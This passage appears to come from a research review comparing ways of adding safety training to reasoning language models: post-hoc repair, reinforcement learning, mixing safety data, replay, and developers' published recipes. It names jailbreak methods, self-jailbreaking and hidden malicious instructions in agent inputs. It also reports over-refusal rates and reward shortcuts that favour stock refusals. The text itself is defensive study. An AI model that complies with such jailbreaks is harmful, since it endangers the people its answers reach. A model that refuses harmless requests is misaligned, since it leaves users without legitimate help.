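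LoRA may also explain why DirectRefusal did so little damage here. The largest drop in any of the seven models was 4.7 points, compared with 31 in *Safety Tax*. The models differ, but the loss varies too much to be a fixed effect of training on short refusals.

To test whether it matters who writes the data, Lee and colleagues had two models of similar size but from different families write refusals for each other. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on refusals from R1's distilled 1.5B model. The distilled model became safer after training on Qwen3-1.7B's refusals, but it also lost accuracy. This is the best evidence that training on unfamiliar writing can damage reasoning.

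Training on unfamiliar writing doesn't always reduce reasoning accuracy. Lee and colleagues measured how predictable each dataset was to Qwen3-1.7B, using perplexity, where 1 means fully predictable. ThinkSafe's data scored 1.55 and STAR-1's scored 7.35, yet training on STAR-1 barely changed the model's reasoning accuracy (64.9% before, 65.0% after). Training on SafeChain lowered it by 3.9 points. Some other property of the refusals must matter too, perhaps their quality.

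### Reinforcement learning as the repair

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to refuse, and DeepSeek used it for the final stage of R1. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared it with SFT on the same STAR-1 requests. The SFT runs used R1's refusals, and a reward model scored the responses in the reinforcement learning runs.

Reinforcement learning improved safety scores more than SFT did on both main models. On AIR-Bench, which covers 314 kinds of risk, R1's distilled 7B model went from 0.26 to 0.59 with SFT and 0.66 with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B went from 0.40 to 0.51 with SFT and 0.58 with reinforcement learning. SFT also transferred poorly to a different architecture, raising scores on another safety test by 0.39 for the 7B model but only 0.02 for IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny.

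The evidence that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning better than SFT is weaker than Jia and colleagues suggest. They argue that SFT degrades reasoning, and it did when they used the SafeChain or R2D-R1 dataset. But with STAR-1, the 7B model's average over four reasoning tests was 54.5% both before and after SFT, compared with 55.9% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B improved slightly with both methods.

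Jia and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning works by making the model less exploratory on harmful requests only. To test this, they measured the model's uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "hmm", where a chain of thought often changes direction. On harmful requests, average uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after SFT and to 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They link the larger fall on AIME problems after SFT to weaker reasoning, but the SFT model's accuracy on those problems was no lower than before SFT. They did not test for over-refusal.

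Over-refusal can be severe after reinforcement learning too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, used GRPO to safety-train R1's distilled 8B model. The model became much safer, but it refused 25.6% of harmless XSTest prompts and lost 4.4 points of reasoning accuracy. GRPO trains a model on its own responses, but this evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal or lost accuracy if the reward favours caution too strongly.

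### When every attempt gets the same reward

GRPO also has a particular weakness as a repair method, because a group of responses that all receive the same reward teaches the model nothing. If the model responds safely with probability *p* and writes *G* responses, the chance that the group contains both safe and unsafe ones is

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

If each response to a request is safe with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe responses is over 99% when *p* is 0.5, but about 34% when *p* is 0.05 and 8% when it is 0.01. The requests that most need repair therefore provide the fewest useful comparisons. In a preliminary run by Chen and colleagues, half of the groups contained no safe response. Eshuijs and colleagues argued that the scarcity of mixed groups can also protect a safe model from a bad reward.

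Training can also make the unsafe responses more varied. Developers often add a bonus for entropy, or variety, to keep the model exploring. When the rewards in a group are equal, only this bonus and the KL penalty influence the update. Chen and colleagues show that, among equally rewarded unsafe responses, the best distribution is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_{H}}$$

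where the two λs are the weights on the penalty and the bonus. Since *a* is below 1, the probabilities become more even. With equal weights, for example, two unsafe responses with probabilities of 80% and 20% move to about 67% and 33%. The model explores different ways of complying without finding a refusal.

Their method, Beacon, makes four changes to GRPO:

- It pairs the best-scoring responses in each group with the worst and keeps the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps.
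- For harmful requests, it also trains the model to imitate a safe response from ThinkSafe's data, which gives it a direction even when all of its own attempts are unsafe.
- It scores responses to harmful requests on safety alone, but for harmless requests a safe response must also be useful and honest to score well.
- It applies a KL penalty towards the original model on harmless requests only.

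On Qwen3-8B, Beacon reduced harmful answers across the same three tests from 26.0% to 2.1%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary GRPO. On R1's distilled 8B model, it reduced them from 52.0% to 8.2%, with 0.4% over-refusal and no loss of reasoning accuracy. Human and automatic judges gave Qwen3-8B almost the same overall safety score. These are the best results among the repairs discussed here, but they don't show that reinforcement learning should replace SFT, because Beacon's training is partly imitation.

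It is less clear which of the four changes matters most. Chen and colleagues tested versions with some of them removed, but the published figures are inconsistent. One version has a reported average error of 2.36% across four equally weighted tests, but its over-refusal rate, one of the four errors averaged, is 14.4%, which would make the average at least 3.6%.

### Harmful aims the model has to infer

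Most of the tests so far use harmful requests that are stated openly or wrapped in a jailbreak. A model that reasons well over long documents can also infer an unstated aim. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested this case by scattering incomplete pieces of a harmful request through a text and ending with a neutral question. As a control, they placed the whole request in the text. They counted a response as unsafe only if a judge gave it the maximum harmfulness score.

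Two versions of R1's distilled 7B model received safety training to restore refusals. One was trained on STAR-1 and the other with SafePath, which trains the model to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder.

| R1's distilled 7B model | Safe when the aim is stated | Safe when the aim must be inferred | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With STAR-1 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% |
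| With SafePath | 100.0% | 82.3% | 41.2% |

STAR-1 and SafePath both made responses safer when the model had to infer a request's harmful aim, but much less reliably than when the request stated it. After STAR-1, 45% of responses to requests with inferred aims were still unsafe. SafePath did better, perhaps because a reminder at the start of the reasoning doesn't depend on what the request looks like. These figures could overstate safety, because a small model that fails to infer the aim will also fail to give a harmful answer.

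This looks like a coverage gap, since STAR-1's examples pair a refusal with a harmful request the model can read directly. The problem extends beyond repaired models. Fu and colleagues also tested 15 leading models, which were safe in every case when a short text stated the harmful aim, but in only 52% to 60% of cases on average when they had to infer it. Difficulty combining the pieces doesn't explain the drop, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed harmless aims from similar fragments 95% to 100% of the time. More reasoning helped the larger GPT-OSS-120B, whose safety rate in the longest texts rose from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort.

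The over-refusal figures differ greatly from those of Lee and colleagues, who found rates of 2.4% for STAR-1 and zero for SafePath on the same 7B model. Their versions, trained with LoRA, were also much less safe on direct requests. Heavier training probably reduces harmful answers but increases over-refusal, while lighter training does the reverse, so a low over-refusal rate means little without the same model's rate of harmful answers. The effect of these repairs on tool use is even less certain, because the studies tested chat responses and not tool calls.

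## Does mixing safety data into the reasoning stage work better?

Mixing safety data into the reasoning stage works well, but there is no good evidence that it works better than adding the same data afterwards. In one experiment, mixing in 50 safety examples brought attack success below 5% with no reported loss of reasoning ability, but no published experiment seems to have added the same 50 examples after the reasoning stage. Reinforcement learning on harmful requests and mathematics together can improve both safety and mathematical performance, though it sometimes increases over-refusal. Developers can also make the earlier safety tuning harder to erode, which has helped with short fine-tuning runs but has not been tested on long chains of thought.

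### Why mixing might help

When a training stage contains only mathematics, refusals can drift with nothing to push them back. Mixing in harmful requests with safe responses adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{reasoning}} + w\,L_{\text{safety}}$$

Here *w* is the weight on the safety examples. If the model gives an example's safe response with probability *p*, the loss on that example is −log *p*, and training on it strengthens the model's preference for that response in proportion to 1 − *p*. The example has almost no effect while the model is reliably safe, and its effect grows as *p* falls. Safety examples can therefore correct small drifts without interfering much with the mathematics training.

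GRPO behaves similarly because it needs groups with both safe and unsafe responses. With eight responses per request, the share of such groups rises from about 8% to 57% as the rate of safe responses falls from 99% to 90%. The training signal therefore gets stronger as refusals begin to weaken, whereas safety training after the reasoning stage may have to start when safe responses are already rare.

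Mixing should also protect reasoning. A later stage that contains only refusals has no examples to preserve mathematical ability, which may partly explain the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) supports this, since removing general reasoning data from its safety reinforcement learning lowered general ability and didn't improve safety.

The argument for separate stages is that the last stage tends to have the most influence, so a developer who cares most about safety might want to put safety training last. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) found this effect in mathematics. When a model was fine-tuned on solutions without chains of thought and then on solutions with them, the second set partly overwrote what the model had learned from the first. A model trained on both sets at once scored lowest before a later round of RLVR but highest after it. None of the data concerned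 harm, so the results apply to refusals only by analogy.

### Fifty examples among a thousand

Yong and Bach tested mixing on s1.1-7B, the model in which they had studied self-jailbreaking. They added random samples from the STAR-1 safety dataset to the model's 1,000 training problems for reasoning, then retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture with the original settings. They did the same with an 8B Llama 3 model.

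| Attack success rate (%) | Qwen, reasoning only | Qwen, 50 safety examples added | Llama, reasoning only | Llama, 50 safety examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, no jailbreak | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| Request reworded in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| Start of the response supplied by the attacker | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

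The paired runs differ only in the 50 examples, so those examples must have caused the improvement. Yong and Bach also report no loss of accuracy on GPQA or MATH500. More safety data might not have helped much, since a Llama model trained on all of STAR-1 had similar attack success rates (7.8% on StrongREJECT and 21.4% on WildJailbreak). Safety training may need to include jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests.

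The retrained Qwen model still wrote self-jailbreaking sentences in about 37% of its safe responses, but its compliance score had fallen, so it was more likely to refuse after writing one. Refusals that follow an argument for complying could be fragile, though this experiment doesn't show whether they are.

The main thing Yong and Bach didn't report is over-refusal. The 50 examples came from a dataset that, when Wang and colleagues used it alone, made models refuse many harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The 1,000 reasoning problems don't sound dangerous, so they may do little to prevent this.

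### The missing test of timing

A fair test of timing would train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 1,000 reasoning problems. One copy would have the 50 safety examples mixed in, and the other would train on the same examples afterwards for the same number of passes. Yong and Bach didn't test adding safety data afterwards, though they point out that Wang and colleagues added STAR-1 after reasoning training.

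They do argue that mixing needs far less safety data than the 1,000 examples Wang and colleagues used. But the two studies started from different models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already refuse, while DeepSeek built R1's distilled Qwen models from versions without chat tuning. Fifty examples may be enough to preserve refusals but too few to teach them, regardless of when the training happens.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned the finished s1.1-7B on three safety datasets, including STAR-1. Safety improved, but reasoning declined with every dataset. Yong and Bach saw no such decline in the mixing experiment, which appears to favour mixing, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different amounts of data and different tests. The decline was also smaller when the researchers refined the safety data first,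 so adding the data after reasoning training can't be the only cause.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) comes closest to a matched test. It used the same reasoning traces in two stages of training Qwen3-4B. Using them directly for SFT left the average attack success rate unchanged. Using them in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, cut the rate from 22.8% to 7.5% and made the model more useful. Adding SFT after mid-training improved safety further. The stage clearly mattered, but the test did not compare mixing safety data into the reasoning stage with using it in a separate safety stage.

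### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless requests

Mixing is harder in reinforcement learning because a model can satisfy a safety reward without reasoning. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a recipe called TARS. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that doesn't write long chains of thought. They taught it to reason with a short round of SFT on about 3,600 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful requests, then trained it with GRPO on a mix of 2,000 harmful and harmless requests.

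For harmful requests, a moderation system scores the answer for several kinds of harm. If *m* is the highest of these scores, from 0 to 1, the safety reward is

$$r_{\text{safe}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For harmless requests, a separate reward model scores how well the answer does the task. In both cases the reward is zero if the chain of thought is not in the right format.

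Kim and colleagues first tried training on harmful requests alone. The reward soon reached its maximum, responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests too. The reward formula helps explain this. When a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, a careful refusal scores 1, but so does a blank answer or a remark that cocktails are sweet. Of the responses that score 1, a stock refusal is the easiest to learn. Once every response in a group scores 1, GRPO does not favor those that involved thought.

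Harmless requests discourage this shortcut because refusing them scores poorly on the task reward. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests and shortened the reasoning. Including harmless requests that sound dangerous reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe.

Across these mixtures, TARS balanced resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests better than SFT, preference tuning or reinforcement learning without reasoning. One jailbreak, PAIR, uses a second model to keep rewording a request until it works. When half the training requests were harmful, the TARS model stayed safe in 94% of the PAIR responses where it finished its chain of thought, compared with 73% for the SFT version. TARS also kept more general ability than SFT or preference tuning.

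TARS has no mathematics stage, and its model learned to reason by thinking about harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether safety training should accompany mathematics training or follow it. The result still applies to any recipe that mixes safety data into reasoning training. If a developer adds harmful requests to a mathematics run and rewards the responses to them only for avoiding harm, the model could learn to refuse everything except mathematics.

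### Learning to recover from flawed reasoning

Most safety examples show sound reasoning from the first word, so they don't teach a model how to recover from a bad start. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a start. The 32B model distilled from R1 gave safe answers to 72.2% of StrongREJECT requests, but only 35.1% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of reasoning written by the much less safe 1.5B model.

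Their remedy is to start some of the model's chains of thought with flawed reasoning during reinforcement learning. For some harmful requests, the chain of thought begins with up to 500 words of another model's unsafe reasoning, and for some harmless requests it begins with reasoning that leads towards a refusal. The model writes the rest, and only the part it writes is used to update it. To earn a high reward, it has to correct the flawed reasoning.

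Peng and colleagues trained the 8B and 14B models distilled from R1 on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems, which had no bad openings. For comparison, they used the same 5,000 prompts for SFT and for ordinary reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Model and training | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
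|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 57.8 | 24.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 | 70.0 |
| 8B, SFT | 73.5 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 63.3 |
| 8B, DAPO | 96.8 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 66.7 |
| 8B, DAPO with bad openings | 99.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14B, before training | 68.7 | 34.4 | 96.0 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| 14B, SFT | 85.4 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| 14B, DAPO | 99.0 | 77.6 | 96.8 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
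| 14B, DAPO with bad openings | 99.0 | 91.7 | 96.8 | 90.0 | 86.7 |

(All figures are percentages and averages of three runs, and higher is better. XSTest here measures helpful answers to harmless requests.)

Ordinary DAPO on the mixture made both models safe on direct requests and barely changed their mathematics scores. The 3.3-point differences on AIME amount to one problem out of 30. It also made the 8B model less helpful on harmless requests, but using the bad openings in training reversed that. The openings helped most against jailbreaks, even though the jailbreak tests didn't include them.

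This works only if the openings are bad. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning instead, the model became less safe than with no openings at all, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning it was given. Using bad openings for every harmful request also worked less well than using them for half, because the model then got no training in starting its reasoning well by itself.

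Both models could already reason when this joint training began. It added safety training afterwards, with mathematics problems included to protect reasoning, so it doesn't test whether safety data would have worked better during the original distillation. The study also provides little evidence that mixing by itself helps SFT. The 8B model trained on STAR-1 alone scored 77.0% on StrongREJECT, 78.4% on XSTest and 81.8% on MATH500, close to the SFT model trained on the mixture. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two datasets contain different requests.

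### Replaying earlier data

Replay means mixing data for abilities a model already has into a stage that teaches a new one. Too little may let the old abilities fade, and too much may slow the new learning. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, adjust the balance automatically during RLVR. (Their method and the bad-openings method are both called RECAP, but they are unrelated.)

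Their method tracks the loss for each objective, such as correct reasoning or locating an object in an image. Let μ be an objective's average loss over the last 10 steps, μ′ its average over the 10 steps before that, and σ a measure of how much the loss fluctuated over all 20. The objective's score and weight are

$$s_k = \frac{\mu'_k}{\mu_k} + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \mu'_k}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/T}}$$

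where *K* is the number of objectives and *T* controls how far the weights can differ. Objectives whose loss is still falling or fluctuating get more weight than those that have settled.

Phan and colleagues tested this on models that process images and text. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they combined about 70,000 reasoning problems with about 321,000 examples of locating objects and 66,000 of reading text, and sampled from the mixture for 500 steps. Training on the reasoning problems alone lowered the model's score on LISA, a test of finding described objects in images, from 65.1 to 57.6.

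| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LISA (perception) | MathVision (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 9.5 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 24.9 |
| Replay with equal weights | 65.2 | 22.1 |
| Replay with equal weights and a KL penalty | 65.1 | 18.4 |
| Replay with adjusted weights | 67.2 | 25.1 |

Replay with equal weights preserved perception but lowered reasoning by almost three points. Adding a KL penalty lowered reasoning by nearly four more points and gave no further protection. A 3B model trained on other data also did better on all six of its tests with adjusted weights than with equal ones.

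The benefit of adjusting the weights is less certain than the benefit of replay itself. Phan and colleagues set *T* to 5. Late in training, the score for reasoning accuracy exceeded the score for correct formatting by only about 0.3, so the weight on accuracy was about 6% higher (*e*^(0.3/5) ≈ 1.06). This difference seems too small to account for the whole gain, some of which may be variation between runs.

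Phan and colleagues compared replay with no replay. They didn't try restoring perception afterwards, or test refusals or over-refusal. Refusals might respond the same way as perception, since both are existing abilities that a reasoning run doesn't exercise.

### Making the earlier safety stage last

Mixing and replay both require whoever runs the later stage to include safety data, and someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on mathematics may not. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the safety stage itself, so that its effects survive ordinary training later.

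Ordinary GRPO maximises the model's average reward. Their method, FRPO, instead maximises the reward that would remain after the worst change that later training might make. Let π be the safety-trained model and *Q* a later version of it. For a given penalty λ on the distance between them, the worst case for one request is

$$\min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi) \right\} = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

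This follows from the same algebra as the ideal RLVR model, with the sign of the reward reversed. The worst *Q* multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−*r*/λ) and rescales, which makes low-reward responses more common.

Suppose one model always earns a safety reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 in nine responses out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Both average 0.9, so GRPO scores them equally. With λ = 0.2, the value used in the main safety experiments, the formula gives 0.9 for the first model but only about 0.45 for the second. The occasional harmful response lowers the score so much because later training could easily make it more common. As λ grows, the formula approaches the ordinary average and FRPO becomes GRPO.

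Sabbaghi and colleagues applied this to Mistral's 7B chat model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on ordinary instructions (Alpaca) or school mathematics (GSM8K). After either kind of fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more HarmBench requests than versions trained for safety with GRPO. After GSM8K fine-tuning, the advantage was larger for Mistral than for Qwen, though FRPO only slowed Mistral's loss of safety.

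Mistral's GSM8K score rose from 48.7% to 56.2% with FRPO and from 48.4% to 55.5% with GRPO, so the FRPO models didn't keep their refusals by learning less. Over-refusal didn't seem to get worse during safety training, since FRPO models earned slightly higher rewards on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Sabbaghi and colleagues tracked general helpfulness after the later fine-tuning but reported no separate test of over-refusal.

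When the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness on 15,000 prompts, smaller values of λ preserved more safety but produced slightly less helpful models. The reward in this stage favoured long, detailed answers, which conflicts with refusing.

FRPO can also protect abilities other than safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics and then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. Its MATH500 score fell from 73.0% to 42.3% when the mathematics training had used GRPO, but only to 64.5% when it had used FRPO. The two versions did equally well on code.

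These experiments show that safety training done first can be made to last longer, but they don't compare this order with mixing in safety data or repairing safety later. Developers can also combine the approaches. Sabbaghi and colleagues had the model generate new responses to 5% of the safety prompts and mixed them into the GSM8K data. After training on this mix, the FRPO model kept more of its safety than the GRPO model did.

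It is unclear whether FRPO would protect refusals through a full reasoning stage. The method assumes that later training stays fairly close to the safety-trained model. Most of 48 fine-tuning runs on Alpaca and GSM8K stayed that close, with a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token. But GSM8K solutions are short. Learning to write thousands of words before each answer could move a model much further, and would also create a chain of thought that the original safety examples never covered.

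## Where do developers place safety training in their published recipes?

Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models on reasoning first and general alignment last. DeepSeek later combined the two in a single stage, then switched to training separate specialist models and merging them, as the AI company Reflection also does. Alibaba and DeepSeek don't say where they add safety examples, and none of the three developers compares different orders on the same model. Reflection discloses the most, and its figures suggest that merging undid more than half of the refusals that safety reinforcement learning had added, along with most of the over-refusal.

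Four technical reports describe the stages in enough detail to compare: *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Stages after pretraining, in order | Where tool use enters | Where safety enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (two largest models) | SFT on reasoning; RLVR; SFT with and without chains of thought; general reinforcement learning | Last stage | Not named |
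| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Specialists; training on their output; one joint reinforcement learning stage | Specialists and joint stage | Not named, apart from "human alignment" |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists; merging by distillation | Specialists | Not named |
| Beam | Two teachers trained in parallel; SFT of a student; merging by distillation | Both teachers | Alignment teacher, student SFT and merging |

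("Not named" describes the account of the training. It doesn't mean that the model saw no safety examples.)

### Reasoning first, general training last

Alibaba trained its two largest Qwen3 models in four stages, a sequence that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces to DeepSeek-R1. The team began with SFT on long chains of thought for problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. It removed questions whose answers it couldn't easily check, which would exclude nearly every harmful request. It then ran GRPO on 3,995 checkable problems, and the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps.

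In the third stage of Qwen3's post-training, supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer either with or without a chain of thought. The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Its stated aims were following instructions, keeping to formats, pleasing users in open-ended conversation, calling tools and handling special cases such as answering from retrieved documents, but did not include refusing harmful requests. One reward came from a model trained on human preferences. That model could have favoured refusals, but *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes its purpose as making responses more engaging and helpful.

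The third stage may help explain why Qwen3 models give more unsafe answers with thinking turned on. Its examples with chains of thought reused the mathematics, code, logic and science problems from the first stage. Creative writing, role-play and general questions appeared only in the examples without chains of thought. If the third stage included any refusals, they were probably also in the examples without chains of thought, so the model would have been trained to refuse only with thinking turned off. The last stage trained both modes and could have narrowed this gap.

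Alibaba tested the 32B model after each of the last three stages, in thinking mode:

| Qwen3-32B | After RLVR | After the second SFT stage | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| In-house tool-use test | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

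The two later stages lowered scores by 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 in programming, which the team accepted in exchange for a more versatile model. These losses are far smaller than the 31-point drop that Huang and colleagues measured after training on short refusals, so general training after the reasoning stage needn't cause a large loss. But the team's comparison of stages includes no safety test. Testing the same three checkpoints on harmful requests would have shown when the model learned to refuse and whether the final stage, which also taught tool use, affected its refusals.

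The smaller Qwen3 models did not go through this sequence. Alibaba trained them to imitate larger models' responses, then to match a larger model's word probabilities on responses they wrote themselves. Many of the safety experiments discussed earlier used these smaller models, such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. These models' refusals probably came largely from the larger models' examples, and readers cannot tell from the published recipe how many of those examples involved harmful requests.

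Alibaba kept the same general order for its later models that process images. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes SFT, then distillation from a stronger model, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, and finally general reinforcement learning.

The Qwen developers also tried adding a dedicated safety stage to a finished model. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which presents a safety classifier, they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B using harmful requests from WildJailbreak, with and without jailbreaks. They used 13,700 training samples in thinking mode and 6,700 in non-thinking mode. To avoid rewarding the model for fooling their own classifier, they used two other models to judge its responses for safety. They also measured refusals and tested the model on mathematics, programming and science. The main Qwen3 recipe lacks this kind of evaluation, but here it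 measures the effect of a safety stage added afterwards.

### One stage for reasoning, agents and alignment

For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in six areas: mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. It then trained the final model on data generated by these specialists, and ran thousands of steps of GRPO on reasoning, agent and "human alignment" tasks together.

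*DeepSeek-V3.2* justifies combining them in a single stage by stating that this balances performance across areas and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training. That agrees with the replay experiments, in which mixing old tasks into a reasoning run preserved old abilities. However, DeepSeek cites no experiment of its own for this claim, and its main list of benchmarks covers knowledge, mathematics, code and agent tasks but not safety.

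A joint stage protects refusals only if it includes situations where the model should refuse. DeepSeek lists about 85,000 agent tasks, more than half of them searches. For its general agent tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, a program wrote both the task and a function that checks the solution. DeepSeek kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model should refuse wouldn't fit this procedure, because the function rewards completing the task.

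For general requests, DeepSeek used a language model to grade responses against a separate rubric for each prompt. Some of those rubrics may have rewarded refusals. If so, training rewarded the model for refusing some conversational requests but for completing almost every tool task. That could leave a gap in safety coverage of tool use, even though all the training happened in the same stage.

DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, on only reasoning data and with a weaker length penalty. Comparing its refusals with the main model's would be an informative but imperfect test of what the non-reasoning data contributes.

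*Kimi K2* (2025) also describes a joint reinforcement learning stage. Its developers first built a large set of synthetic agent data, then trained the model in real and simulated environments. The model doesn't use extended thinking, so its recipe is more relevant to tool use than to long chains of thought.

### Merging specialists

DeepSeek dropped the joint stage in its next major model. For DeepSeek-V4, it trained more than ten specialists, each with SFT followed by GRPO, and merged them by on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model, called the student, writes its own responses. At every token, training then moves the student's probabilities towards those of a specialist, called the teacher. With teachers π₁ to π_N and weights *w*_i, the student π_θ minimises

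$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i\right)$$

Suppose that at the start of an answer to a harmful request, the student would refuse with probability 0.6 and comply with probability 0.4, while its teacher would refuse with probability 0.99. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.18. If the student's probability of refusing rises to 0.98, the divergence falls to about 0.004. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities even if every response it wrote complied, whereas it would learn nothing from those responses under GRPO.

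On-policy distillation can therefore transfer refusals efficiently, but only from a teacher that refuses and on prompts that call for refusal. *DeepSeek-V4* gives mathematics and coding experts as examples but doesn't name a safety expert.

DeepSeek's explanations for its last two recipes are hard to reconcile. It recommended joint reinforcement learning in 2025 to avoid forgetting, then distillation in 2026 to avoid the loss of performance "often encountered" in mixed reinforcement learning. Each method may have worked better than its predecessor in DeepSeek's setting, but the published explanations aren't evidence about which one best preserves refusals.

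### How Reflection trained Beam

For Beam, its first open model, Reflection trained two teacher models from the same checkpoint. The agentic teacher learned coding, mathematics, science, search and professional work. The alignment teacher learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness, along with tool use in cooperation with a simulated user. Safety training therefore took place alongside the main reasoning run, in a different copy of the model.

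The alignment teacher also needed some skill at reasoning and agentic work. About 58% of its SFT examples came from data shared with the agentic teacher, including software engineering, science and command-line use. Safety data made up 1.6% of the examples but only 0.18% of the tokens, so safety examples were much shorter on average.

Reflection wrote the safety examples using deliberative alignment, a safety training method for reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024. The method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, so safety training covers the chain of thought as well as the final response. With refusal examples that contain no reasoning, a model has to infer the rules from individual cases.

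Reflection's version works as follows:

1. A model receives the safety policy and a request, and writes several chains of thought with answers.
2. A judge discards responses that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.
3. Another model rewrites the remaining chains of thought so that they discuss safety principles in general terms and don't recite the policy.
4. Reflection removes the policy from the prompt and trains Beam's alignment teacher on the result.

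Because the policy is absent during training, the model must learn to bring up the relevant principles itself. Wang and colleagues used written policies similarly for STAR-1. Reflection added multi-turn conversations to its examples. In some, the assistant has already given harmful help, and Reflection trained the model only on the last response, where the assistant recovers and refuses. This addresses attacks in which the user supplies the beginning of a compliant response.

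Reflection built the dataset in rounds. After training a model, it searched for prompts that drew harmful answers or needless refusals from that model and added those prompts to the next round's data.

### Safety rewards that include tool use

Safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning. They included single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks and agent tasks with dangerous tool calls or malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The prompts ranged from harmless to borderline to plainly harmful, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Reflection dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably after SFT.

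A judge rewarded the model for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones. Redirecting means helping with a different, safe goal, such as offering prevention advice. For jailbreaks, the judge was also given the underlying harmful intent, and for agent tasks it was given the unsafe action. An agent can earn these rewards by not acting, unlike the rewards in DeepSeek's trip-planning tasks.

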